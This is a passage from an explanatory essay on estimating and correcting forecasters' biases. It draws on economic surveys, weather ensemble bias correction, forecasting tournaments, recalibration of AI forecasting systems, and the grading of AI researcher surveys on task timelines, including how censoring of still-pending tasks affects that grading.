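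A gap in the record can distort the combined forecast even when nobody's opinion changes. If Anna forecasts inflation of 2% and Ben 3%, their average is 2.5%. When Ben misses a survey, the average drops to 2%, and an observer may think economists have become less worried about inflation. Gaps can similarly distort weights based on past errors, because someone who joined after 2022 has no large errors from the inflation surge and will look better than a colleague who was forecasting during it.

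Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, tried two solutions. The first was to fill in the missing forecasts. The analyst guesses the missing values, estimates how each person's forecasts relate to everybody else's, uses these relationships to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle. If Ben is usually half a percentage point above the others and they now average 2%, his missing forecast becomes about 2.5%. This keeps the panel's average stable, but the analyst learns nothing new about Ben's skill from a forecast he never made.

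The other solution, which Capistrán and Timmermann describe as simple, ignores individual records. The analyst regresses past outcomes on the panel's average forecast x̄:

outcome = a + b × x̄ + noise

Suppose this gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.7. An average forecast of 4% then becomes 3.4%, 2% stays the same, and 1% becomes 1.3%. The intercept and slope correct a bias the panel shares, and the analyst needs only two coefficients however many forecasters there are. Capistrán and Timmermann found that entry and exit could greatly affect the usual combination methods, and that their bias-adjusted average worked well in practice.

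Their result is more encouraging than Croushore's, probably in part because his corrections applied the errors of the 1970s to a period when inflation was about to fall. Even a simple correction, with two coefficients estimated from 40 outcomes, raises the squared error by about 5% if the forecasts were already unbiased. A constant bias therefore has to be larger than about a quarter of the typical error before correcting it improves the forecasts.

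Economic evidence on discounting old data is also mixed. Eklund and colleagues cite a large comparison by Clark and McCracken in which averaging across models was consistently among the best methods, while fixed moving windows and discounted regressions were among the worst. But in Eklund and colleagues' own theory of random jumps, the squared error over a long record of T observations is proportional to T/3 if the analyst uses all the data, 7T/54 after averaging over windows of every length, and m/3 with a fixed window of m observations. For 200 quarters, any fixed window shorter than about 78 quarters would therefore have a smaller error than the average over windows.

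These formulas describe only the error from old jumps, not the noise in each estimate, which is greatest for short windows. Clark and McCracken's results suggest that noise is often the bigger problem in real economic data.

### Daily bias correction in weather forecasts

Weather services have far more errors to learn from. They run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The forecasts can still be too warm or too cold at a particular place, for example because the model's mountains are lower than the real ones.

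The American weather service corrects its global ensemble with a decaying average, which Cui, Toth and colleagues (2012) describe in *Bias Correction for Global Ensemble Forecast*. Every day, the service updates a separate estimate of the bias for each location, quantity and forecast length:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

This is the constant-gain filter from the earlier sections with a gain of 2%. The forgetting factor is 0.98 per day, the effective memory is 50 days, and an error loses half its weight after 34 days. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 2°C and are independent, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.2°C.

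The correction adapts slowly when meteorologists upgrade the model. If an upgrade shifts the bias by 1°C, the estimate moves by 0.45°C after 30 days, 0.7°C after 60 days, and 0.9°C after almost four months. With a weight of 10% on the latest error, the estimate would move by 0.9°C in 22 days, but its standard error would more than double.

A bias might also swing with the seasons, from +1°C in winter to −1°C in summer. With a 2% weight, the estimate lags by about 40 days and its swing is too small, so the corrected forecasts still have a seasonal bias of about ±0.65°C. Last January's errors would be a better guide to this January than November's errors, but the decaying average gives them almost no weight.

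### Forty days against four years

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested whether forecasters should bring back such old data. They corrected temperature forecasts for 15 weather stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, made 12 to 72 hours ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their method treats the temperature as normally distributed, with

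mean = β₀ + β₁ × ensemble mean

ln(standard deviation) = γ₀ + γ₁ × ensemble standard deviation

The β coefficients correct the bias and the γ coefficients correct the stated uncertainty. Lang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the data and estimating the coefficients.

| Method | Data | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window | latest 40 days | fitted afresh every day |
| Regularized window | latest 40 days | one small step each day from yesterday's coefficients |
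| Extended window | latest 40 days, plus 81 days around the same date in earlier years | fitted afresh every day |
| Smooth seasonal model | all days from four years | fitted once, with coefficients that follow a yearly cycle |

An earlier study by Gneiting and colleagues found that windows of 30 to 45 days worked best and that performance slowly declined as windows grew longer. But longer windows also mix seasons. The extended window avoids this by using old errors only from the same time of year.

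In Lang and colleagues' comparison, both methods that used several years of data beat the 40-day window, with a median improvement of about 3 to 5% on a score that compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. With only 40 days of data, the coefficients fluctuated and were sometimes unrealistic, especially those for the uncertainty. The regularized window was steadier but adapted slowly when the seasons changed, and it did worse than the plain window at mountain stations.

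The study period also included a break on 8 March 2016, when the European Centre introduced a model with a finer grid. This changed the height of the model's terrain and so probably its temperature bias. Lang and colleagues expected the upgrade to affect temperature forecasts more than most upgrades did. In one test, they trained the smooth seasonal model only on data from the old version, then applied it to the new version for two years without updating it. The 40-day window contained no data from the old version after 40 days.

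At stations in the plains and near the foot of the Alps, the methods with long memories still did better. In the mountains, they lost their advantage after the upgrade, probably because the change in terrain had the greatest effect there. They regained it in a later test whose training data included errors from both versions.

The earlier condition for pooling errors across a break helps explain these results. With 40 new errors and about 300 old ones, a plain average of all the errors beats an average of the new ones alone only if the shift is smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.34°C if daily errors have a standard deviation of 2°C. The real threshold is higher because successive days have similar weather, so 40 days contain less information than 40 independent errors. Lang and colleagues also had to estimate four coefficients at each station, which makes extra data more valuable.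 They caution that other upgrades might give different results.

A bigger change can reverse the ranking. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) tested corrections to electrical load forecasts with different forgetting factors, and the best memory was much shorter during a lockdown than before or after it. Like Bernaciak and Griffin's method, the paper's method combines several memories and favours those that have recently done well. It had the lowest error in all four periods among the methods in the paper's main comparison.

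### Rerunning the forecaster on old dates

After an upgrade, meteorologists can also run the new model on old dates, starting from the weather as it was then, and compare these "reforecasts" with what happened. The European Centre routinely runs its current model for the same calendar dates in each of the past 20 years, so users get two decades of errors from a model that may be only a few months old.

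With reforecasts, the analyst doesn't have to choose between recent errors and many errors. All the errors come from the current model, however old the weather is, so the analyst doesn't have to discount them for changes in the model. Reforecasts are particularly useful for rare events such as heavy rain, since a 40-day window may contain none. Some problems remain, because the climate changes and older observations give the model a less accurate starting point.

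Nobody can rerun a human expert in this way. An AI researcher in 2026 can't apply their current judgment to only the information available in 2019, because they know what happened next. Asking them to ignore it doesn't solve the problem, since it has already shaped their ideas about which methods work and which trends matter.

The fisheries study comes closer to a reforecast, because the researchers already knew the true state of each stock. An analyst could similarly ask AI experts about obscure test results they haven't seen. This would measure their current bias on such questions, but not on famous milestones or events several years away.

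An analyst can rerun an explicit rule, such as extending the last three years of test scores, on past data. This measures the rule's own errors, which are a fair guide to its future accuracy only if the analyst didn't choose the rule because it fits the past. A rule that an analyst designs in 2026 will probably do better on data from 2020 to 2025 than one they would have chosen in 2020.

### What carries over to AI experts

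Estimating a constant bias with a standard error one-fifth of the standard deviation of a single forecast error takes 25 independent errors. A daily weather forecast produces that many in less than a month, and a quarterly survey in just over six years. An AI expert with two resolved questions a year would need more than twelve years, and the bias would probably have changed by then.

A large panel only partly makes up for having few resolved questions. Suppose each error contains a shared part and an individual part, both with a variance of 1. After six resolved questions, one expert's average error has a standard error of 0.58. Averaging 20 experts reduces it to 0.42, and adding more experts can't reduce it below 0.41, because they all face the same six outcomes. Twelve questions with the same 20 experts would reduce it to 0.30. An analyst should therefore look for more resolved questions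 before recruiting more experts.

Estimating separate weights for AI experts has little value with so few outcomes. The economic evidence favours a simple average with, at most, a small correction for the experts' shared bias. Old errors can still be worth keeping if they come from similar conditions, as the weather results show. For AI, this could mean choosing past questions with the same subject and horizon as the new one, even if some are old.

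The weather service's forgetting factor doesn't carry over to AI experts. A daily factor of 0.98 compounds to 0.0006 over a year, which would leave an AI expert with almost no record. Lang and colleagues' finding that old errors usually remain useful after an upgrade doesn't carry over either, because a finer grid is a small change compared with the arrival of large language models, which may have shifted experts' biases much more.

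AI forecasts also take longer to resolve. In experiments with machine forecasts of several kinds of data, *Training on the Future* (2026) found that the best forgetting factor was higher, meaning a longer memory, when outcomes took longer to arrive. This makes sense if part of the bias is temporary. If that part halves every year, only a quarter of it remains after two years, so an analyst who reacts strongly to a newly resolved two-year forecast will correct for a temporary bias that has mostly gone. If the bias follows a random walk instead, the delay doesn't affect the best gain, because no part of the bias is expected to fade.

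After a lasting break, delay is a more basic problem, because no forgetting factor can estimate the new bias until forecasts made since the break resolve. For two-year forecasts that takes two years, and until then the analyst has to rely on shorter forecasts or judgment.

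## Forecasting tournaments: how long a good track record lasts

A forecasting tournament can score the same person on a hundred questions a year, because the organizers write many questions that resolve within months. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. Over four years its tournament collected more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions, according to Atanasov (2021).

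One tournament question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Such questions have a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer, so forecasters can't reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards. Outside tournaments, they have plenty of "rhetorical cover" for doing so (Tetlock, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.50 from exaggerating to 90%. Participants received a few hundred dollars whatever their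 accuracy, so the main incentive was a public leaderboard.

### How far accuracy persists

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of the project's forecasters through its first two years. IARPA chose the 199 questions, which stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters could pick which ones to answer, so someone who picked easy ones would score well without being skilled. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared each person's score on a question with everyone else's on the same question.

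After the first 25 questions had closed, researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each attempted only about 15 questions. The two groups differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations on the remaining 174 questions, and the gap lasted until the end of the second year.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. It also reports that about 70% of the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% selected each year, kept that status the following year.

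The correlation of 0.65 could be below 1 because people's skill changed or because each year's scores contain noise. Mellers and colleagues' data help separate the two. Their two-year scores had an internal consistency of 0.88, which implies that two one-year scores would correlate at about 0.79 if skill never changed. The observed 0.65 therefore suggests that true skill correlates from one year to the next at about 0.65/0.79, or 0.8. This estimate is rough because the 0.65 and 0.88 come from different groups of forecasters, but it suggests that noise accounts for more of the shortfall from 1 than changes in skill do.

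The superforecasters' record is harder to interpret. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. Either the project had a looser rule for keeping the status, or something else kept these people's accuracy high, possibly the elite teams the project put them in. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they didn't fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, but by then they were working with other top forecasters.

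The same problem affects the ordinary participants to a lesser degree. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with working in a team and 0.17 with training in probability. Most people who had a team or training in the first year kept it in the second, so some of the persistence in their scores may be due to their working conditions. An analyst who hires a forecaster for a good record should ask whether the forecaster will still have the same team.

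### Past scores, test scores and effort

A newcomer to a tournament has no track record, so the organizers have to rely on tests. Mellers and colleagues found that scores on an abstract reasoning test had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, and political knowledge had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation for the reasoning test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability.

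Effort was a better indicator. How often people updated their forecasts correlated with accuracy at 0.49. But updating helps partly because later forecasts can use later news, and the association disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how quickly a track record becomes more useful than tests. They used data from a later IARPA competition, which had 326 volunteers and 188 questions in 2018, and 547 paid participants and 398 questions in 2019. They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and correlated participants' accuracy in the two halves. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019, depending on the accuracy measure. The paid participants' scores contained less noise because they answered about 55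 questions each, while the volunteers answered about 14.

In 2018, test scores, age, gender and education together explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than these measures did, at first mostly because of effort. With fewer than 40 resolved questions, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. After 80 questions, the best model, which combined past accuracy, effort and test scores, explained 57% of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions.

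Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that tournament designers need 100 or more questions that resolve soon to get reliable scores, and note that a tournament on distant events may not have them.

### Weighting good forecasters and recent forecasts

Himmelstein and his co-authors also tested whether track records improve the combined forecast. They estimated skill from the first 124 questions of 2018 and used it to weight people's forecasts on the last 64.

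| Basis for the weights | Mean Brier score on later questions |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.271 |
| Tests and background only | 0.239 |
| Past accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty | 0.251 |
| The same, also adjusted for time left when forecasting | 0.240 |
| The same, also favoring questions that separate good forecasters from bad | 0.238 |
| The same, plus tests and background | 0.236 |

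The best weights based on past performance alone reduced the score by 12%, and weights based on tests reduced it by almost as much. Past performance predicted individuals' later skill better than tests did (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.30), but this advantage nearly disappeared when many forecasts were averaged.

Weighting worked less well in surveys of economists, where few schemes beat a simple average. The tournament volunteers probably differed more in skill than professional economists do. Himmelstein and his co-authors also only ranked the forecasters, which takes less data than estimating how everyone's errors are related.

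Platforms also have to decide how much weight to give forecasts that people haven't updated for a while. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has used a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. It numbers the forecasts from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the 25 who updated most recently have about 78% of the weight. The discount depends on how many people have forecast since, so an old forecast loses influence faster on a popular question. This rule discounts old information but doesn't correct anyone's bias. Metaculus has also published a forecast that accounts for people's track records.

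In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's success to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and using new algorithms to combine their forecasts.

### A changing belief with a fixed bias

One of the project's statistical models appears in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, whose overconfidence factor the first section described. The model uses a Kalman filter to track the crowd's changing belief about an event, but the factor that the paper calls bias stays fixed.

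The data came from 2,365 people who forecast 166 yes-or-no events between September 2011 and May 2013. On each question they rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. Most gave only one forecast per question, so a different set of people spoke up each day. The model has two equations, both in log-odds:

person's forecast = b × crowd belief + noise

today's crowd belief = γ × yesterday's crowd belief + shock

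The crowd belief is the probability that a well-calibrated forecaster with the group's information would give. Each question has its own γ, usually above 1 because uncertainty shrinks as the deadline approaches. Shocks represent the effect of news. If γ is 1.01 and no shocks occur, a belief of 73% rises to 86% after 60 days.

Each of the five expertise levels has a single value of b for all 166 questions and the whole period. A value above 1 again means overconfidence.

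Forecasts alone can't determine b, because doubling every b and halving every crowd belief, measured in log-odds, gives the same forecasts. The researchers set b to 1 for the middle group and estimated everything else relative to it. They then used resolved questions to find the number to divide the crowd beliefs by to give them the best scores. Suppose the first step gives a belief of 73%, which is 1 in log-odds, and the best divisor is 0.6. The belief becomes 1.67, or 84%, and the middle group's b becomes 0.6. Until questions resolve, an analyst can tell that one group is more confident than another but not whether either is overconfident.

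All five groups were underconfident, though people who rated themselves as more expert were less underconfident. Individuals may still have been well calibrated. When well-calibrated people have different evidence, their average forecast is too close to 50%, because each of them lacks evidence that the others have.

The next table compares the model with simpler methods and weights every question equally. These Brier scores count only the squared error for "yes", so they run from 0 to 1 and are half as large as the ones above.

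| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Moving average of probabilities | 0.102 |
| Moving average, recalibrated with a flexible curve | 0.091 |
| Moving average of recalibrated log-odds | 0.090 |
| Crowd-belief model without recalibration | 0.089 |
| Crowd-belief model with recalibration | 0.082 |

Recalibration reduced the model's score by 8%, and the full model's score was 20% below that of the simple moving average. The researchers estimated the correction on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every question. But they didn't separate early questions from late ones, so the correction for a 2011 question could draw on outcomes from 2013. The result supports recalibration within a period when conditions are similar, but it doesn't show whether a correction from the first year would have worked in the second.

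The model could be extended to let b drift, but with 166 questions over 19 months, each new quarterly value of b would have to be estimated from only about 26 questions.

### Recalibrating AI forecasting systems

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI systems do the forecasting, and it has tried recalibrating them after the fact. The usual method, called Platt scaling, is

new log-odds = a + c × old log-odds

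where a corrects a bias towards yes or no and c corrects overconfidence. On forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, this improved the systems' average Brier score by 0.016 for yes-or-no questions and 0.005 for multiple-choice questions. The improvements were small but very unlikely to be chance.

Another group applied the method to an AI system's forecasts on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. The Brier score fell from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. However, the group hadn't recalibrated the crowd's forecasts in the same way, and an informal check on different questions didn't reproduce the result.

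An adjustment that fits old data can make new forecasts worse. Metaculus adjusted one system's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to the human crowd's, and they did get closer. But in a live tournament in late 2025, the adjusted version earned 2.76 points per question, while the original earned 4.71.

The correction for an AI system also goes out of date when its developers switch to a new underlying model, which may happen before enough questions have resolved to estimate a and c. The developers can run the new model on old questions, as meteorologists do with reforecasts. But the model may have learned the answers in training, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well.

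### Skill and the direction of error

An analyst who wants to correct a forecaster's bias needs to know its direction, which Brier scores don't show. Suppose Anna gives a 40% chance to each of ten events and six happen. The next year she gives 60% to each of ten others and four happen. Her average Brier score is 0.56 in both years, even though she went from underestimating how often the events happen by 0.81 in log-odds to overestimating it by the same amount.

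Comparing people on the same question also hides any bias they share. If every forecaster had been 20 percentage points too low on the same questions, the best forecasters would still have ranked highest, and the correlation between years could have been just as high. The persistence of skill therefore does not rule out a large shared bias that changes sign.

The crowd-belief model can't detect such a bias either, because multiplying log-odds by a constant moves forecasts towards or away from 50% but never across it. The researchers also reversed about half the questions, turning a 30% chance of yes into a 70% chance of no, so that half the outcomes would count as yes. This would mostly cancel out a general tendency to say yes too often.

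Geopolitical questions have no natural common direction. "Yes" may mean a coup on one question and a peace treaty on the next, so a forecaster can assign probabilities that are too high on both without having a consistent view of the world. AI progress can be faster or slower than forecast, which gives AI questions a common direction and lets the analyst look for a shared bias. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about AI progress, some of which have since resolved.

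The tournaments also took place while world politics was fairly stable. They covered 2011 to 2015 and parts of 2018 and 2019, mostly with questions that closed within months, and no event in those years changed world politics as much as large language models changed AI. An analyst can reasonably expect a good geopolitical forecaster to remain good for a year or two. An AI expert's record from before late 2022 deserves less confidence, because the knowledge that made the expert accurate then may be much less useful now.

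## Surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Early predictions about AI were mostly too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't after 61 years, so his signed error on the logarithmic scale is −1.1 at best. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away.

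Surveys are better evidence of what a profession thinks than published predictions, because many researchers answer the same questions. People who publish predictions may hold unusually bold views.

### Four surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. The best-known question is when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table lists the dates by which the combined answers give a 50% chance.

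| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the surveys asked nearly the same questions each time, but of largely different people. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents, about 6%, had also answered in 2016. The 2016 and 2022 surveys recruited from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and had response rates of 21% and 17% respectively. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), recruited from six venues.

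AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They believe the panel has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for recruitment. Those researchers are also the most likely to know about unreleased systems.

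Turning the answers into one date takes some judgment, because different methods give different dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, the median answer for full automation of labor was 100 years, whereas the combined curve gives 122 years.

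### Grading the 2016 survey

Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counts as feasible if a top lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, graded these forecasts six and a half years after the survey. The definition included a one-year allowance, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved with the forecasts for 5.5 years. The experts' probabilities added up to about 9 tasks, and he judged that AI had achieved 10. The signed error in log-odds was only +0.1. Without the allowance, the forecasts imply 11 or 12 tasks and the error is −0.2.

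Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, using the version that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. They scored 0.21, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. He then checked whether they would have done better with longer or shorter waiting times.

| Change to every waiting time | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
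| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Levermore's scores suggest that the experts' timing was close to ideal, but much of the contrast comes from rounding. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had given. A task with a 50% date of five years therefore counts as 50% likely by 5.5 years, but moving that date to six years drops the forecast to 10%. The last column instead uses forecasts interpolated along straight lines from zero at the survey date through the three dates for each task. With this method, changing every wait by a factor of 1.2 makes almost no difference. The record is still weak evidence against a bias as large as a factor of 1.5.

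The experts were better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. Someone who gave every task a 29% chance would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts' score. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about the order. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded forecasts is 0.27.

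In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Alexander graded the same survey later in 2023 by comparing each task's 50% date with the date AI achieved it. He counted six tasks as early and six as late, counting overdue tasks as late, though the dates in his table suggest seven or eight late ones. Only one task fell outside the experts' range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it hadn't.

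The two graders mostly agree. Alexander's list for 2016 has all ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved, plus the high-school essay, which Levermore had marked as not yet achieved. But when Alexander graded the 2022 survey, he no longer counted transcribing speech as well as a human or making a new video of a scene from a different angle. Levermore's 90% interval for the number achieved runs from 7 to 15. The error in waiting times was about −0.2 on the logarithmic scale if the true number was 7 and about +0.4 if it was 15, so even the sign of the 2016 panel's bias depends on the grader.

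Forecasts also depend on how the survey words the question. Respondents gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song. When the survey asked instead for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%, about 1.0 lower in log-odds than 50%. That difference is ten times the error Levermore found. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. A correction learned from one kind of question may therefore not apply to the other.

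Grading the 2016 forecasts in late 2026 would be a much better test, because the 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have now arrived, compared with 11 in 2023. With the same straight lines, the forecasts imply that 18 or 19 of the tasks should be feasible by now.

### Grading the 2022 survey

The 2022 panel answered a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, nine of the 32 tasks came earlier than the panel's 50% dates and none came late. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Alexander describes these eight as outside a 90% confidence interval, but the range from a 10% date to a 90% date is an 80% interval. The predicted order of the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

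AI had achieved three of the nine tasks before the survey, so the answers about them weren't really forecasts. AI Impacts kept these tasks so that the questions would match those of 2016. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. AI could group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python code by 2021, but the panel expected both in 2025. Some respondents may have assumed that the questions meant something harder, because it's odd to be asked when AI will do something it has already done.

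That excuse doesn't work for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey ended. The panel's median forecasts for those tasks ranged from four to ten years. The ninth task, writing a high-school essay, followed in 2023, two years before its forecast date.

Yet even these six are odd as forecasts, because under the survey's definition of "feasible", a task that a lab achieved within a year of the survey was already feasible when respondents answered, and the correct waiting time was zero. The experts had misjudged what the best labs could already do, which outsiders had little chance of knowing. ChatGPT's release then made those abilities widely known. Some of the 2022 panel's bias may therefore have disappeared within months, and an analyst who adjusted 2023 forecasts for all of it would probably overcorrect.

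### Why no task could be late

The earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander graded the survey in 2023. No task could have been late by then, however optimistic the experts had been, so the count of nine tasks early and none late is weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

Even a perfect panel would have seemed far too cautious to a grader who looked only at resolved tasks. Suppose there are 32 tasks, each with the same chance of being achieved in any year, and experts correctly put all the 50% dates five years ahead. After one year, AI will have achieved about 13% of the tasks, or four of them, all at least four years before their 50% dates.

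Censoring means that, for a task AI hasn't achieved yet, the grader knows only that the wait is longer than the time since the survey.

### Counting the tasks still pending

The simplest remedy, which Levermore used for 2016, is to add up the experts' probabilities that each task would be achieved by the grading date and compare the sum with the number of tasks achieved. This method counts every task, including those not yet achieved.

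An analyst who knows when each task happened can use more of the information. Let Fᵢ(t) be the forecast probability that task i happens within t years, and fᵢ(t) its density. If the grading takes place c years after the survey, then

likelihood = product of fᵢ(tᵢ) over achieved tasks × product of (1 − Fᵢ(c)) over pending tasks

The analyst multiplies all the forecast waiting times by the same factor and chooses the factor that maximizes the likelihood. A factor below one means that AI arrived sooner than forecast. A task that AI has not yet done raises the estimated factor, especially if the experts were confident that AI would have done it by now.

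For example, suppose experts forecast a median wait of five years for each of ten tasks, and a grader checks the forecasts after two years. Three tasks have been achieved by then, after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 years. Their signed errors are +2.30, +1.61 and +1.20, an average of +1.71, so the forecasts seem too long by a factor of 5.5.

Including the other seven tasks removes most of the apparent bias. If each task has a constant chance of being achieved per year, the best estimate of that chance is the number of tasks achieved divided by the total waiting time. The three achieved tasks took a total of 3 years and the seven pending ones have so far taken 14, so the rate is 3/17 per year and the median wait is 3.9 years. The signed error is ln(5/3.9), or about +0.24, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the remaining bias could easily be chance. A simple count gives a similar result, because the forecasts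 implied that 2.4 tasks would be achieved and 3 were.

We can apply the same count to the 2022 survey. AI had already achieved three of its 32 tasks, and it achieved six of the remaining 29 within about a year. The experts gave most of those six less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. In the table, we assume that they gave the 29 tasks an average chance of between 5% and 10%, and we include the 2016 survey after one year for a fair comparison.

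| Survey | Time since survey | Tasks expected | Tasks achieved | Signed error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 year | about 1 | 0 | can't be calculated |
| 2016 | 5.5 years | about 9 | 10 | +0.1 |
| 2022 | about 1 year | 1.5 to 2.9 | 6 | +0.9 to +1.6 |

The 2022 panel still looks too cautious after allowing for censoring, but the evidence is much weaker than the nine-to-nil count. If the 29 outcomes were independent and had an average probability of 10%, six or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With an average probability of 5%, that falls to 0.3%. But the outcomes weren't independent, because a single product accounted for five of the six, so the experts may have been biased or may have been surprised by one unlikely event.

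Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a test score at the end of a given year, avoid censoring because every question resolves on schedule.

### Experts who always name the same distance

Alexander suggests that the experts may not have changed between 2016 and 2022, even though the 2016 panel's errors were close to zero and the 2022 panel's were large and positive. Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, is an old observation that AI forecasts always put the big breakthrough about thirty years ahead. Experts might treat smaller tasks the same way, using "six years" to mean roughly "hard but not impossible", whatever the date.

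If an expert always answers D years and the event happens in year T, the signed error of a forecast from year s is

ln(D) − ln(T − s)

The error is negative while the event is more than D years away, zero when it is exactly D years away, and positive after that. The table assumes the event happens in 2023. One expert always says the event is six years away. Another also says six years in 2016, but then moves the predicted date later by only half a year each year.

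| Year of forecast | Actual wait | Error, always six years | Error, date slips half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 years | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2018 | 5 years | +0.18 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 years | +0.69 | +0.29 |
| 2022 | 1 year | +1.79 | +1.10 |

An analyst who saw only these errors would think that the expert's bias had changed sign. But for an event actually forty years away, the same answer of six years has an error of −1.9. This habit could explain both Simon's optimism and the 2022 panel's caution, so a correction learned from tasks that were about to happen could be badly wrong for distant ones.

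The surveys fit the slower version better. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for the median task moved three years later. The date for the high-school essay moved from 2023 to 2025, so its error rose from about zero to about +1.1 even though the wording hadn't changed. Dates for some other tasks moved earlier, especially for those that had seemed most distant. The date for proving publishable mathematical theorems moved 29 years earlier.

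A forecast date that keeps slipping isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose a task depends on a breakthrough that has a 7% chance of happening each year. Until the breakthrough comes, a well-informed expert will always be right to say that the task is about ten years away. Repeating that forecast is a mistake only if the expert ignores signs of progress. The best evidence that the 2022 panel did so is the poker task, whose forecast date slipped by eight years although AI had already achieved it.

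The pattern also didn't hold for HLMI. If researchers had kept saying 45 years, as they did in 2016, their answer in December 2024 would have been 2069 instead of 2042. After ChatGPT, the panels clearly reacted to events, so an analyst can't assume that researchers still have the habit, if they ever did.

### Revisions are not errors

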